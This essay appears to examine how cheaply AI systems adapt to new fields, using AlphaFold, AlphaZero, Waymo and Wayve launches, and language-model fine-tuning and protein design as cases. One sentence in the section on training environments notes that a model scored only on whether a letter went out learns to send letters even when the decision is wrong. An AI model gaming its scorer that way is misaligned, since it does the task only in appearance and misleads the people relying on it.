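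Even DeepMind's earlier work on proteins did not carry over directly to AlphaFold 2. The first AlphaFold had won the 2018 round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives its summed score as 52.8, against 36.6 for the next group. Jumper and colleagues nevertheless call AlphaFold 2 "a completely different model". In the 2020 round, CASP14, its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

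AlphaFold 2 learned partly from its own output. An early version predicted the shapes of about 350,000 proteins, and the team trained the final version on a mixture of its more confident predictions and measured structures. This is as close as the system came to self-play. In chess, the rules determine the true result of every practice game, whereas AlphaFold could only select predictions by its own confidence. Its training still depended on the measured structures for information about how proteins fold.

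Those structures were expensive to measure. Jumper and colleagues put the number of unique proteins with a measured structure at around 100,000. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that solving one can cost $100,000 or more. At that price, recreating the archive would cost about $10 billion. Training AlphaFold, by contrast, took about eleven days on 128 chip cores. DeepMind could adapt its method cheaply because others had spent decades collecting the data. A field without such an archive would have to pay for one first.

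### How AlphaFold 3 became broader

AlphaFold 2 described shapes in terms of amino acids, so it had no natural way to represent a drug molecule or a strand of DNA. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced both main modules. The module that replaced the Evoformer is simpler and relies much less on related sequences. The other new module works directly with the positions of atoms. It is trained to recover correct positions from versions with random noise added, and it makes a prediction by starting from noise and removing it step by step. All molecules are made of atoms, so the same procedure can handle proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and drugs.

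AlphaFold 3 outperformed strong specialist methods in every category its developers tested except RNA, where it did not match the best entry from a team with human experts. The new design also introduced faults, such as sometimes predicting orderly structure in regions that have none. The developers reduced this problem by training the model on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold.

The team had noticed that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's second module reduced accuracy only modestly. Some of the specialised machinery that had seemed essential in 2020 was therefore unnecessary, at least by 2024. So the success of a highly specialised system is weak evidence that a more general one would fail. But the Protein Data Bank already contained structures of nearly all the types of molecule that AlphaFold 3 added, so its broader scope is not evidence that the same design would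 work where no comparable archive exists.

### Two readings of AlphaZero

AlphaZero's results can be read as a demonstration of generality, but the three games it mastered, chess, shogi and Go, are all two-player board games on a grid. A single algorithm, with almost the same settings for each game, beat specialised programs that experts had refined over many years. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it could potentially master "any perfect information game", meaning any game in which nothing is hidden from the players. Because the three games are so similar, these successes are much weaker evidence about medicine or driving than three successes in unrelated fields would have been.

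AlphaZero can also be read as showing where the method stops working. The method needs a simulation fast enough to run millions of attempts and a clear score to judge them by. The first version played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. At five minutes per attempt, one robot doing a physical task would need about 418 years to make as many attempts, and a thousand robots would need about five months.

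The table gives a rough judgement of how several fields meet the two conditions.

| Field | Cheap attempts? | Clear score? |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | Yes, from the rules | Yes, win, draw or loss |
| Video games | Yes, by running the game | Yes, points |
| Formal mathematics | Yes, in a proof checker | Yes, the proof is valid or not |
| Software with automated tests | Usually | Mostly, though tests miss some faults |
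| Video compression | Yes, by compressing the file again | Mostly, from file size and picture quality |
| Protein structure | No, physical simulation is too slow | Only after a laboratory has measured the structure |
| Household robots | Only in approximate simulations | For some tasks |
| Cancer treatment | No | Only after months or years, and doctors weigh outcomes differently |

The later systems fit the second reading well. MuZero and AlphaProof applied the approach to new fields, but in both, attempts were easy to make and had a clear score. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites later work that applied MuZero to video compression, which nearly meets the same conditions. DeepMind used a different method for proteins, where those conditions don't hold.

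The first reading is still right about the method within these limits, but the limits can move. Few people would have called school mathematics a game with a simulator before Lean and an automatic translator made it one. In such cases, building the simulator or the score is part of the work of adapting the method. Anyone could have checked for both conditions in 2017, since the first AlphaZero paper states that the program knew the rules perfectly and used them in its search. Those conditions would have been a better guide to where the method would go next than AlphaZero's margin over Stockfish.

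### One function, many consequences

AlphaFold 2 only predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, so its function is as narrow as a chess program's. But researchers who study malaria and those who study plant enzymes can both use its predictions without training anything, and DeepMind and a European partner have released more than 200 million of them for free. Using AlphaFold for another research topic takes almost no extra work, whereas predicting something else, such as how a drug binds, required a partly new system. In this respect AlphaFold is more like the microscope, an invention of a method of invention, than the electric motor.

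The economists Hill and Stein have the most convincing evidence of how much AlphaFold has changed research. Among roughly 570,000 well-catalogued proteins, only about 8 per cent had a measured structure before DeepMind released its predictions in July 2021. The predictions added little for those proteins but a lot for the rest, so Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups changed. Publications on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. Papers on the unsolved proteins were also about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

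Laboratories kept measuring structures at about the same rate, partly because AlphaFold usually shows a protein in one default state, and researchers often want to know its shape when it is bound to something else. They also used the predictions to speed up their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, it is much easier to work out a structure from the data with a similar one as a starting point. By early 2024, when researchers solved a new structure with no close measured relative and reported their starting point, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

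Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found larger effects on experiments. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more measured structures, compared with a baseline of other structural biology. Their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind but reports that it kept full control of the methods and analysis. The two findings can both be true. If users made up a fifth of the field and produced 45 per cent more, the total would rise by only 9 per cent. But productive researchers may have adopted AlphaFold first, in which case some of the difference existed before they used it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to match similar researchers but could not rule this out. The same users published only 2.5 per cent more papers.

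AlphaFold's reach across fields is wide but uneven. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson counted nearly 41,000 papers that build directly on it, more than half of them in biochemistry. Among papers linked to it indirectly, through citations of other papers, biochemistry's share falls to 30 per cent, about the same as medicine's. However, researchers can cite the tool without relying on it.

Hill and Stein found no significant shift in early drug research towards the newly predicted proteins, but their estimate is imprecise and misses experiments that drug companies never publish. They suggest that researchers first have to establish what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which still takes long experiments in cells and animals. They think this explanation is more likely than another they considered, that laboratories had already solved the structures of most proteins that drugs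 could target. They note that approved drugs act on only about 15 per cent of an estimated 4,500 such proteins.

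## Driverless cars: the cost of each new city

DeepMind had to train a new network for every board game. A driverless taxi company can use the same software in each new city, but it still has to test whether the software drives well enough there. Much of this testing happens on public roads, on dates that anyone can look up. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its taxis to the public in 15 American cities by mid-September 2026. Few other AI capabilities give outsiders so many successive launches to check whether the cost of adapting to a new setting is falling.

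### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo takes roughly the same steps in each new city. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) described the early steps for Munich in August, and Waymo (2026) repeated them almost word for word for Toronto in October.

1. Employees drive the cars by hand and record a high-definition map, a detailed model of the streets that the software can consult later.
2. The software drives, with a trained specialist behind the wheel who can take over.
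3. Engineers compare its driving with a baseline from earlier cities, look for local peculiarities and adjust the software where they need to. They test the changes on the road and in simulation.
4. The specialist gets out, and only employees ride.
5. Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list.
6. Anyone with the app can order a ride.

The third step would shrink if the software were becoming more general. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the local differences that require changes are "becoming fewer with every city". Waymo is claiming that each new city requires less adaptation, but it did not say how many differences it had found in any city. It sends corrections to all its cars in regular software releases, so work done for Miami can also help in Denver. With expert systems, work done for one field did not carry over to others in this way.

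Waymo still has work to do in a city after it opens service there. In Las Vegas, it started with 24 square miles around the Strip and added the airport five weeks later. In Dallas, it was about to start driverless tests on freeways in August 2026, more than five months after the first public riders. In late October, Waymo said it would add nearly 250 square miles across five cities within a week, about ten times the initial Las Vegas area. The number of cities is therefore a poor measure of how much of each one the cars can reach.

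Some of the cost of each new city comes from running a fleet. In Toronto, a fleet-management company will look after the cars, and Waymo expects to create hundreds of jobs over time in maintenance, customer service and test driving. Any taxi firm would need maintenance and customer service staff, so only the test drivers count towards the adaptation cost.

### Has the wait become shorter?

The table lists when Waymo began testing in each city and when members of the public, often by invitation only, could first ride without a driver. Many of the starting dates are approximate. Some are the dates Waymo announced that testing would begin, and its cars had visited a few of the cities before that.

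| City | Testing began | First public driverless rides | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2016 | October 2020 | about 4 years |
| San Francisco | 2009, in the wider Bay Area | August 2023 | about 14 years |
| Los Angeles | 2022 | March 2024 | about 1½ years |
| Austin | 2023 | March 2025 | about 2 years |
| Atlanta | 2024 | June 2025 | about 1 year |
| Miami | early 2025 | January 2026 | about 1 year |
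| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | 2025 | February 2026 | about 1 year or less |
| Nashville | 2025 | April 2026 | about 1 year |
| San Diego | early 2025 | 1 September 2026 | about 1½ years |
| Denver | September 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 1 year |
| Tampa | November 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 9 months |
| Las Vegas | early 2025 | 14 September 2026 | about 1½ years |

The interval fell a lot after the first two cities, where Waymo was still inventing the technology. Since Atlanta it has stayed at around a year, with no clear trend.

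The stage between first running cars with nobody at the wheel and carrying public riders has shortened much more than the launch as a whole. In Phoenix, Waymo began running empty-driver-seat cars in late 2017, almost three years before it opened driverless rides to the public. On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced in *From the road* that driverless rides for employees would soon begin in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Las Vegas opened to invited riders within ten weeks and the other three cities within eight. The time from invited riders to open service varies more. It was six weeks in Tampa and San Diego, more than five months in Dallas and nearly eight months in San Antonio.

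The number of cities that Waymo can prepare at once has grown fastest. It opened five cities between 2020 and 2025, and ten in the first nine months of 2026. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reported that another city had reached driverless testing by October. This growth contradicted critics who, as Electrek recalled, said until late 2025 that Waymo's technology was impressive but could not scale. Their forecast was reasonable after two or three launches, but a long first adaptation is weak evidence that the tenth will also be long, particularly when the company is still building the core technology during the first.

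Calendar time is a poor measure of the work each city takes, though. A company can open more cities at once by hiring more test drivers, just as IBM may have added later cancers to Watson faster by assigning more people to them. Waiting for regulators can also delay a launch. In *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, Campbell (2026) dates California's approval to 14 August, and San Diego opened 18 days later. The year and a half in the table therefore probably overstates how long the engineering took. The hours of specialist driving in each city before the cars ran without a specialist would be a much better measure, but Waymo's launch announcements don't include them.

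The order of the cities also matters, because Waymo may have started with the easy ones. Most of the first eleven have mild winters, and most are in the southern half of the country. In Denver, Detroit and Toronto, the cars will have to drive in regular snow. The adaptation cost could then rise again, as with the technology in the first section's table that started cheap but never recovered the cost of its core.

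### New countries and new permissions

Waymo's plans abroad allow more time than its recent American launches needed. Its Munich service is due to open towards the end of 2027, about 16 months after the announcement. Browning (2026), in *Waymo joins Uber and WeRide in Madrid robotaxi race*, reports that manual driving was due to start in Madrid in autumn 2026, with a driverless service planned for 2027. Waymo does not plan to carry riders in Toronto until 2028, at least 14 months after testing began there. These dates are targets, and Waymo may have allowed more time than it needs.

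Waymo planned to start a pilot with passengers in London in April 2026 and a commercial service in September, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*. A driverless service there needs one body to list the vehicle as safe for London, another to issue a permit, and the city's transport authority to consent. None of these steps was complete by late August. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, blames the delay on infighting at the transport authority and a power struggle at City Hall, along with technical hiccups.

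As with medical scans, adapting driverless cars to a new place takes technical work, proof and permission. Permission seems to vary most between countries, and it depends least on how general the software is. London's timetable would have slipped in much the same way even if the cars had driven there perfectly from the first day, so a late launch abroad is weak evidence that the technology has reached its limits.

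### One learned model and no detailed map

Wayve, a British company, is trying to remove most of the local work. It trains a single neural network, which it calls a foundation model, on driving data from many places and expects the network to drive in a new city as a human visitor would, from what it can see. The cars use no high-definition map, so Wayve skips the first of Waymo's steps.

Wayve's most informative result comes from moving its model from Britain to the United States, where cars drive on the other side of the road. By the company's account, the model needed about 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks, to come close to its British performance. A single car could gather that much in the same period by driving nine hours a day. Watson lacked a comparable figure for how much new material it needed to reach a stated standard in a new domain. If Wayve's figure is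 right, most of what the model had learned in Britain carried over. However, one transfer can't show whether the amount of data needed changes with each move, and the standard was the model's own performance in Britain with a human ready to intervene.

In 2025 Wayve took one model on a tour of cities without retraining it. Its paper *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90 cities, which the cars visited in 90 days on three continents. They did more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas. The routes included back streets in Yokohama and storm-soaked highways in Montana. The tour later passed 500 cities.

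| Cities among the first 90 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| New to Wayve's test fleet | 62% | 56 |
| Only sparse data, from carmakers or other fleets | 47% | 42 |
| No earlier data at all | 14% | 13 |

The strict zero-shot test therefore covered about 13 cities rather than 90. The model had already trained on a little local driving in most of the other new cities. Thirteen is still a good number for this kind of test, and far more than the three board games people used to draw conclusions about AlphaZero.

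Wayve's account of the tour leaves out how often the safety driver in each car had to take over, so readers can't judge how well the cars drove. The company also chose the routes and reported its own results. Zech and colleagues compared their pneumonia network's accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital with its accuracy where it was trained. Wayve could make a similar comparison by reporting miles per intervention in London, in cities where it had little data, and in the 13 where it had none. If the figure for those 13 cities were close to London's, the tour would be strong evidence that the model generalises across cities. Without such figures, the tour shows that the model can get around unfamiliar places under supervision, which older systems that depended on a map could not do at all.

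### Driving well and driving alone

Wayve's tour and Waymo's launches measure different things, so comparing Waymo's nine months in Tampa directly with Wayve's one day per city would be a mistake. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles. A passenger who takes five-mile trips would experience one such error every 200 trips and would probably call the car a good driver. It might well be safe with a human at the wheel. But 100 of these cars, each driving 100 miles a day with nobody inside to correct them, would make ten dangerous errors a day.

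Removing the human thus requires a far lower error rate, and the lower the rate, the more driving it takes to measure it. Let *r* be the number of fatal crashes per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is about

e^(−*rn*),

which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better than that, a company would need about 300 million miles without a single fatal crash. The fleet of 100 cars, covering 10,000 miles a day, would take 82 years. All of Waymo's driverless driving up to the end of June 2026 came to about 270 million miles.

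Less severe crashes are more frequent, so they provide evidence much sooner. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. This implies that human drivers would have had about 1,025, or nearly four per million miles, while Waymo's cars had about 185. At the human rate, the fleet of 100 cars would have about three injury crashes in 80 days, so having none in that time would be good evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers. Since even Waymo's cars have some crashes, a real test would take longer, though still months rather than decades.

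No company can afford enough driving in each city to prove that its cars handle the rarest dangers safely. Waymo instead compares its software's driving in a new city with a baseline, to show that it drives much as it did in earlier cities, and then relies on its record from those cities. If this inference is sound, Waymo needs only enough driving in each new city to show that the software behaves similarly, and proving safety costs less as the record grows. Aidoc could rely less on earlier evidence for medical scans, because it had to test each new finding separately.

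Waymo's safety record in its older cities may not carry over to new ones. Its published comparison with human drivers covers the first five cities to open (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) and none of the ten that opened in 2026. A danger peculiar to one of the new cities, such as an underpass that floods, would not appear in that comparison, and a few months of local driving might not reveal it either. The 95 per cent reduction that Waymo reports in crashes with serious injuries is impressive evidence about the first five cities. It is probably a good forecast for newer cities such as Tampa, but it does not measure safety there.

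Wayve has yet to face this test. Its first paid rides in London, with Uber, began in September 2026 with a driver in every car, and EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported that the drivers were still there on 1 November. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars have private-hire licences, which legally require a human, and that nobody had yet used the separate route to a driverless permit. The drivers therefore don't show that the software falls short. A lack of local data can't be the reason for them either, because London is one of the four places where Wayve runs its own data-collecting fleet.

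Wayve's approach, which needs no map, could still turn out to be much cheaper if mapping is most of the cost of entering a new city. But if most of the money goes on establishing that the car can drive alone, a company without maps saves only the smaller part, and it may have to do more testing to make up for the information a map would have supplied.

### From more cities to other machines

Each city has its own roads, habits and rules, so each is a separate domain. But these domains are very similar, and customers in all of them want the same service. Success in 15 cities is good evidence that Waymo has a driving product it can extend, but almost no evidence that the software could do any other job. A sixteenth city would hardly change that, and the same is true of Wayve's 500 cities. Evidence of wider reach would have to come from other machines that use the same trained model.

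So far most of the reuse has been between vehicles. Waymo's sixth-generation system drives the Ojai, an electric van built by the Chinese company Zeekr. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reported in August that any rider in San Francisco, Phoenix or Los Angeles could get one. The same system has begun to drive the Hyundai IONIQ 5, again with a specialist on board. A new vehicle therefore sends Waymo back to its second step, even in cities where its software already drives.

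Trucks are the next step beyond new cities. They have different buyers, carry goods instead of people, need longer to stop and may pull a trailer that swings wide on corners. Waymo developed self-driving trucks alongside its taxis for several years, then put most of that work aside in 2023 to concentrate on taxis. That was a spending decision and doesn't show that the software couldn't be adapted to trucks. Waabi, a Canadian company, built its system for long-distance trucks and announced in January 2026 that it would use the same system in taxis on Uber's network. If Waabi publishes how much new data the taxis needed and how much of the safety evidence from trucks still applied, that will be a better test of generality than another dozen taxi launches. A forklift or farm robot that ran on the same model would be stronger evidence, because it would work away from roads, without lane markings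 or traffic lights to rely on.

Driverless cars could also matter to the whole economy without their software ever learning another task, provided that other industries start to invent things that depend on driverless transport. Economists often count the railway and the motor car among general-purpose technologies, although each does only one thing, because so many industries reorganised around cheaper transport. AlphaFold also has a narrow function and many different users.

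There is little sign yet of businesses reorganizing around driverless cars. In October 2026 Waymo announced that receipts for business rides would go straight into a company's expenses software. That reduces data entry, but the company is still using the car as an ordinary taxi, much as the first factory owners with electric motors used them to turn the old line shaft. A retailer moving its warehouse because its vans no longer need drivers would be stronger evidence.

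## Large language models: one system, many fields, and the hidden cost of each

Unlike a driverless taxi, a large language model can switch between different jobs, such as drafting a contract and helping with a chemistry problem, without new engineering. It learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous collection of writing. As recently as 2021, AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a long-running Stanford study, classed every leading AI application as narrow. But the panel thought language models were a promising route to more general systems, because a trained model could take on difficult tasks immediately or after a little fine-tuning.

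That has largely happened, but it is less clear who pays for the adaptation. Someone who gets a good answer about insurance law sees almost no cost, though the developer may have spent months collecting insurance cases and hiring lawyers to mark answers. If most of a model's breadth comes from such work, the model is more like a large bundle of narrow products than its users can tell.

### Five ways to adapt a model

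Suppose an insurer wants a model to decide household claims and write to the customers. In one claim, a washing-machine hose burst and flooded a kitchen while the owners were away for 40 days. The policy covers burst hoses, but not in a home that has been empty for more than 30 days.

The cheapest method is to write instructions. An employee describes the job in a page or two, and the model receives this description with each claim. Its parameters stay the same. The model would probably handle ordinary claims sensibly, but it doesn't have the 30-day rule, so it might well approve this one.

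The insurer can also put a few past claims and their decisions in the prompt as examples. The model can infer from these how long a letter should be, or that the firm treats slow leaks as wear and tear. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports the effect of examples on a trivia test. GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with several dozen. But examples help only with what they show, and the insurer's may not include a claim on an empty house.

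Supplying documents and tools costs more. A search program splits the insurer's policies into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the claim and adds them to the prompt, which now includes the 30-day clause. To use a tool, the model writes a request containing, say, a policy number. Ordinary software then looks up the number in the claims database and returns the result as text. Much of this work is on the insurer's own systems. For example, if the database spells one street five ways, someone has to fix that whichever model the firm buys.

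Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The insurer collects perhaps 5,000 decided claims, and training adjusts the parameters to make decisions like those more probable. This suits habits that nobody has written down, such as whether a neighbour's weekly visit means that a home was not empty. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) described a popular shortcut in *LoRA*. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. The shortcut leaves each matrix *W* alone and adds a correction to it:

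*W* + *BA*.

Here *B* is tall and narrow, *A* is short and wide, and training changes only those two. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. Training then takes little computing, and most of the effort goes into collecting decisions that are consistent with one another.

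The most expensive method is practice in a purpose-built training environment. For the insurer, this would be a copy of the workplace in which mistakes do no harm, with invented customers, a working claims system and a program that scores the outcome. The model attempts the whole job. It opens the file, asks the owners for the dates of their trip, checks the policy, and pays or refuses. In one common version of the training, the model tries the same claim several times. If attempt *i* earns a score *r*ᵢ and the average score is *r̄*, training makes the steps of that attempt more or less likely in proportion to

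*r*ᵢ − *r̄*.

If two of eight attempts reach the right decision and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Training then strengthens those two by 0.75 each and weakens the other six by 0.25 each. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The builders therefore need many hard tasks that the model can sometimes solve, and harder ones as it improves. They must design the scoring program as carefully as the tasks. If it checks only whether a letter went out, the model will learn to send letters even when the decision is wrong.

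This is only the typical order of cost, and connecting a 30-year-old database can easily cost more than fine-tuning. Whichever method the insurer chooses, someone also has to check the results. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one letter in 100 is wrong, the insurer needs about 300 letters without an error, by the same arithmetic as for driverless cars. Checking them at ten minutes each takes an experienced claims handler 50 hours, although the instructions took only an afternoon to write.

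### Specialist models against general ones

If fields differ enough, a model trained for one of them should beat a general model there. In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg spent heavily to build such a model, BloombergGPT, which had 50 billion parameters and was trained on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. It outperformed open models of similar size on financial tasks. Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tried OpenAI's general models on some of the same tests. The scores below are out of 100.

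| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 |
| Answering linked questions about company reports | 43 | 76 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 |

A much simpler program trained only to find names in such agreements scored 83, well above both. So a cheap model built for a single, well-defined job could still win, while the expensive one built for a whole industry mostly lost. GPT-4 was probably larger and had more training, and it may have seen these public tests before, so the result doesn't show that financial text was useless. But a bank thinking of training its own model in 2023 did risk seeing a general one overtake it within the year.

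In medicine, the lead changed several times. Google researchers built the medical models in the next table, and Microsoft researchers tested the general models on the same questions, which imitate the American medical licensing exam.

| Date | Model | Type | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Med-PaLM | Medical | 67.2% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, simple prompts | General | 81.4% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | Medical | 86.5% |
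| November 2023 | GPT-4, elaborate prompts | General | 90.2% |
| May 2024 | Med-Gemini | Medical | 91.1% |
| November 2024 | o1-preview | General | 96.0% |

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) explains the elaborate prompts. For each exam question, a program searched a bank of practice questions for the most similar ones and showed them to GPT-4, along with reasoning that GPT-4 itself had written. It then asked the new question several times with the options in a different order and took the most common answer. This changed none of GPT-4's parameters, but it used thousands of medical questions with known answers, so "prompting alone" still required data from the field. The technique also helped on exams in subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, raising GPT-4's scores by about seven points on average.

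These comparisons can't separate the effect of specialisation from those of size and date, because each new model was also more advanced than the last. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer comparison in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared publicly available medical models with the general models their developers had started from, and chose the best prompt for each. With three examples in the prompt, the medical language models did better in 12.1 per cent of comparisons, worse in 38.2 per cent, and tied in the rest. At least on exam-style questions, further medical training mostly brought no improvement.

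General models have also done better in more recent contests. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and its companion system for geometry scored 28 points out of 42, after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and each scored 35, enough for a gold medal. Google's model was much more general than AlphaProof, but Google had given it a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems.

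Specialising can still bring a small advantage. GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI announced in April 2026, scored 75.1 per cent on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. Two general models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 73.2 and 55.0 per cent. The gap between the general models was about ten times the gain from specialising.

### Proteins from a general model

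Protein design is a harder test for a general model because the specialist programs are so good. AlphaFold predicts the shape of an existing protein, while a design program creates a new one, often to attach to a chosen target in the body. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general models could design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code.

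The main experiment, described in 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), concerned small proteins called binders. GPT-6.2 worked from the three-dimensional structures of five targets. For one of them, a receptor called IL-7Rα, the model first proposed two ways a binder might attach, then wrote and ran code to explore which shapes and amino acids would support them. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes without using any specialised biology model. Specialised models then supplied amino acid sequences for those shapes and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets.

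The breakdown by target comes from oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

RFdiffusion, a specialised program, is the natural comparison. Its developers reported a success rate of 19 per cent in 2023 across five targets. Three of those targets, PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA, accounted for only nine of GPT-6.2's 35 successes. If OpenAI spread its designs evenly across its targets, GPT-6.2's success rate on those three was below 5 per cent, so the gap between the two systems may be wider than the difference in their overall rates. But the laboratories ran their tests separately and may have set different thresholds for binding, so any exact comparison is doubtful.

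A lower success rate may not matter much to a user. A laboratory has to test about nine designs to find one binder at a success rate of 10.9 per cent, and about five at 19 per cent. The four extra tests may well be cheaper than learning to run a specialist program, just as a standard circuit was often cheaper than a more efficient custom part.

Onava also tested new sequences for existing antibodies and similar molecules. GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound (70 per cent). Of 272 redesigned fragments from five therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound (66 per cent). These rates are so much higher largely because the starting molecules already worked, and the model only had to change them without stopping them from binding.

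oaoage reports that OpenAI's strongest model, which is internal, scored 43.7 per cent on a computer test of building a protein around a required part. RFdiffusion scored 27.8 per cent, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly less than that. GPT-6.2 succeeded 93 per cent of the time at fitting small molecules into proteins, compared with 50 per cent for the specialist DiffDock-L. The models were weak at AlphaFold's task of predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and memorised answers may have inflated some of the scores. OpenAI itself warned, when writing about an earlier model it had trained specially on protein data, that computer tests in this field are "often of limited value". The binding results deserve more weight, although a protein that binds is still far from being a medicine.

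GPT-6.2 needed specialist tools, which limits how far this result extends to other fields. In a field without an archive like the Protein Data Bank to train such tools on, it would have had no comparable way to pick its best candidates. The meaning of the result also depends on how GPT-6 was trained. If it learned to design proteins from textbooks, research papers and general coding practice, the result is strong evidence that skills carry over between fields, but if OpenAI built protein exercises into the training, it mainly shows that one model can hold another speciality.

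### The argument that progress is piecemeal

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, thinks much of the recent progress in language models comes from preparing them for particular tasks. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* (2025), he accepts that they are far more general than a program trained to play chess or predict house prices, and attributes their breadth to the range of subjects on the public web. But developers have now used nearly all of that data. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in finance, they have to find or generate relevant data, then clean it, remove duplicates and reword it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng points out that people generalise much further from far less practice.

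Others have drawn stronger conclusions from the same facts. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, developers would have little reason to pay to train them on spreadsheets beforehand. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Patel a month earlier that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins everything, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours.

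The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write and mark tasks for AI developers, said that autumn that it was paying these specialists over $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year at that rate. Relying on specialists to teach models their fields looks uncomfortably similar to how IBM taught Watson about cancer.

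However, spending on this scale is weaker evidence for Ng's view than it seems. A developer whose models learned nothing outside the fields it paid for would have to buy data for every field. But a developer who found that each environment improved performance in many fields would also buy a lot, because each purchase would be worth more. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing how much each additional field cost.

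Ng's argument is about where the models' breadth comes from. He expects rapid progress to continue, partly because the models generalise to a limited degree.

### A cost paid once, and skills that carry over

Defenders of the general-purpose view can answer that most users never face this cost. If a developer spends $10 million training its model to handle insurance claims and 2,000 insurers use it, the cost comes to $5,000 per insurer. XCON's rules about computer parts, by contrast, served a single manufacturer. Each insurer must still supply its own policies and check the results, but it starts with a model already trained to handle claims.

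Sharing the cost works only where there are enough customers. In a trade with 40 firms that would each pay $100,000, the developer could collect at most $4 million and would not spend $10 million on preparation. At $10 million a field, covering 1,000 fields would cost $10 billion, and developers would begin with the most profitable. Small fields would have to rely on whatever the model had learned elsewhere, so its usefulness to them would depend largely on how much of that learning carried over.

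Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They sorted 62 sets of language tasks into 12 groups, such as translation and judging sentiment. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on all the groups but one, with every task written as an instruction, and tested it on the remaining group. They then repeated this with different groups left out. The model did better than the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 sets of tasks, with no examples in the prompt for either.

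When the team fine-tuned the model on the same tasks without the instructions, its average score on the held-out tasks was 37 instead of 55. The model had therefore learned to follow instructions in general, as well as to do the particular tasks. The benefit also depended on model size. Fine-tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, perhaps because learning the practised tasks used up their capacity. Someone who tested only small models would have concluded that nothing transfers.

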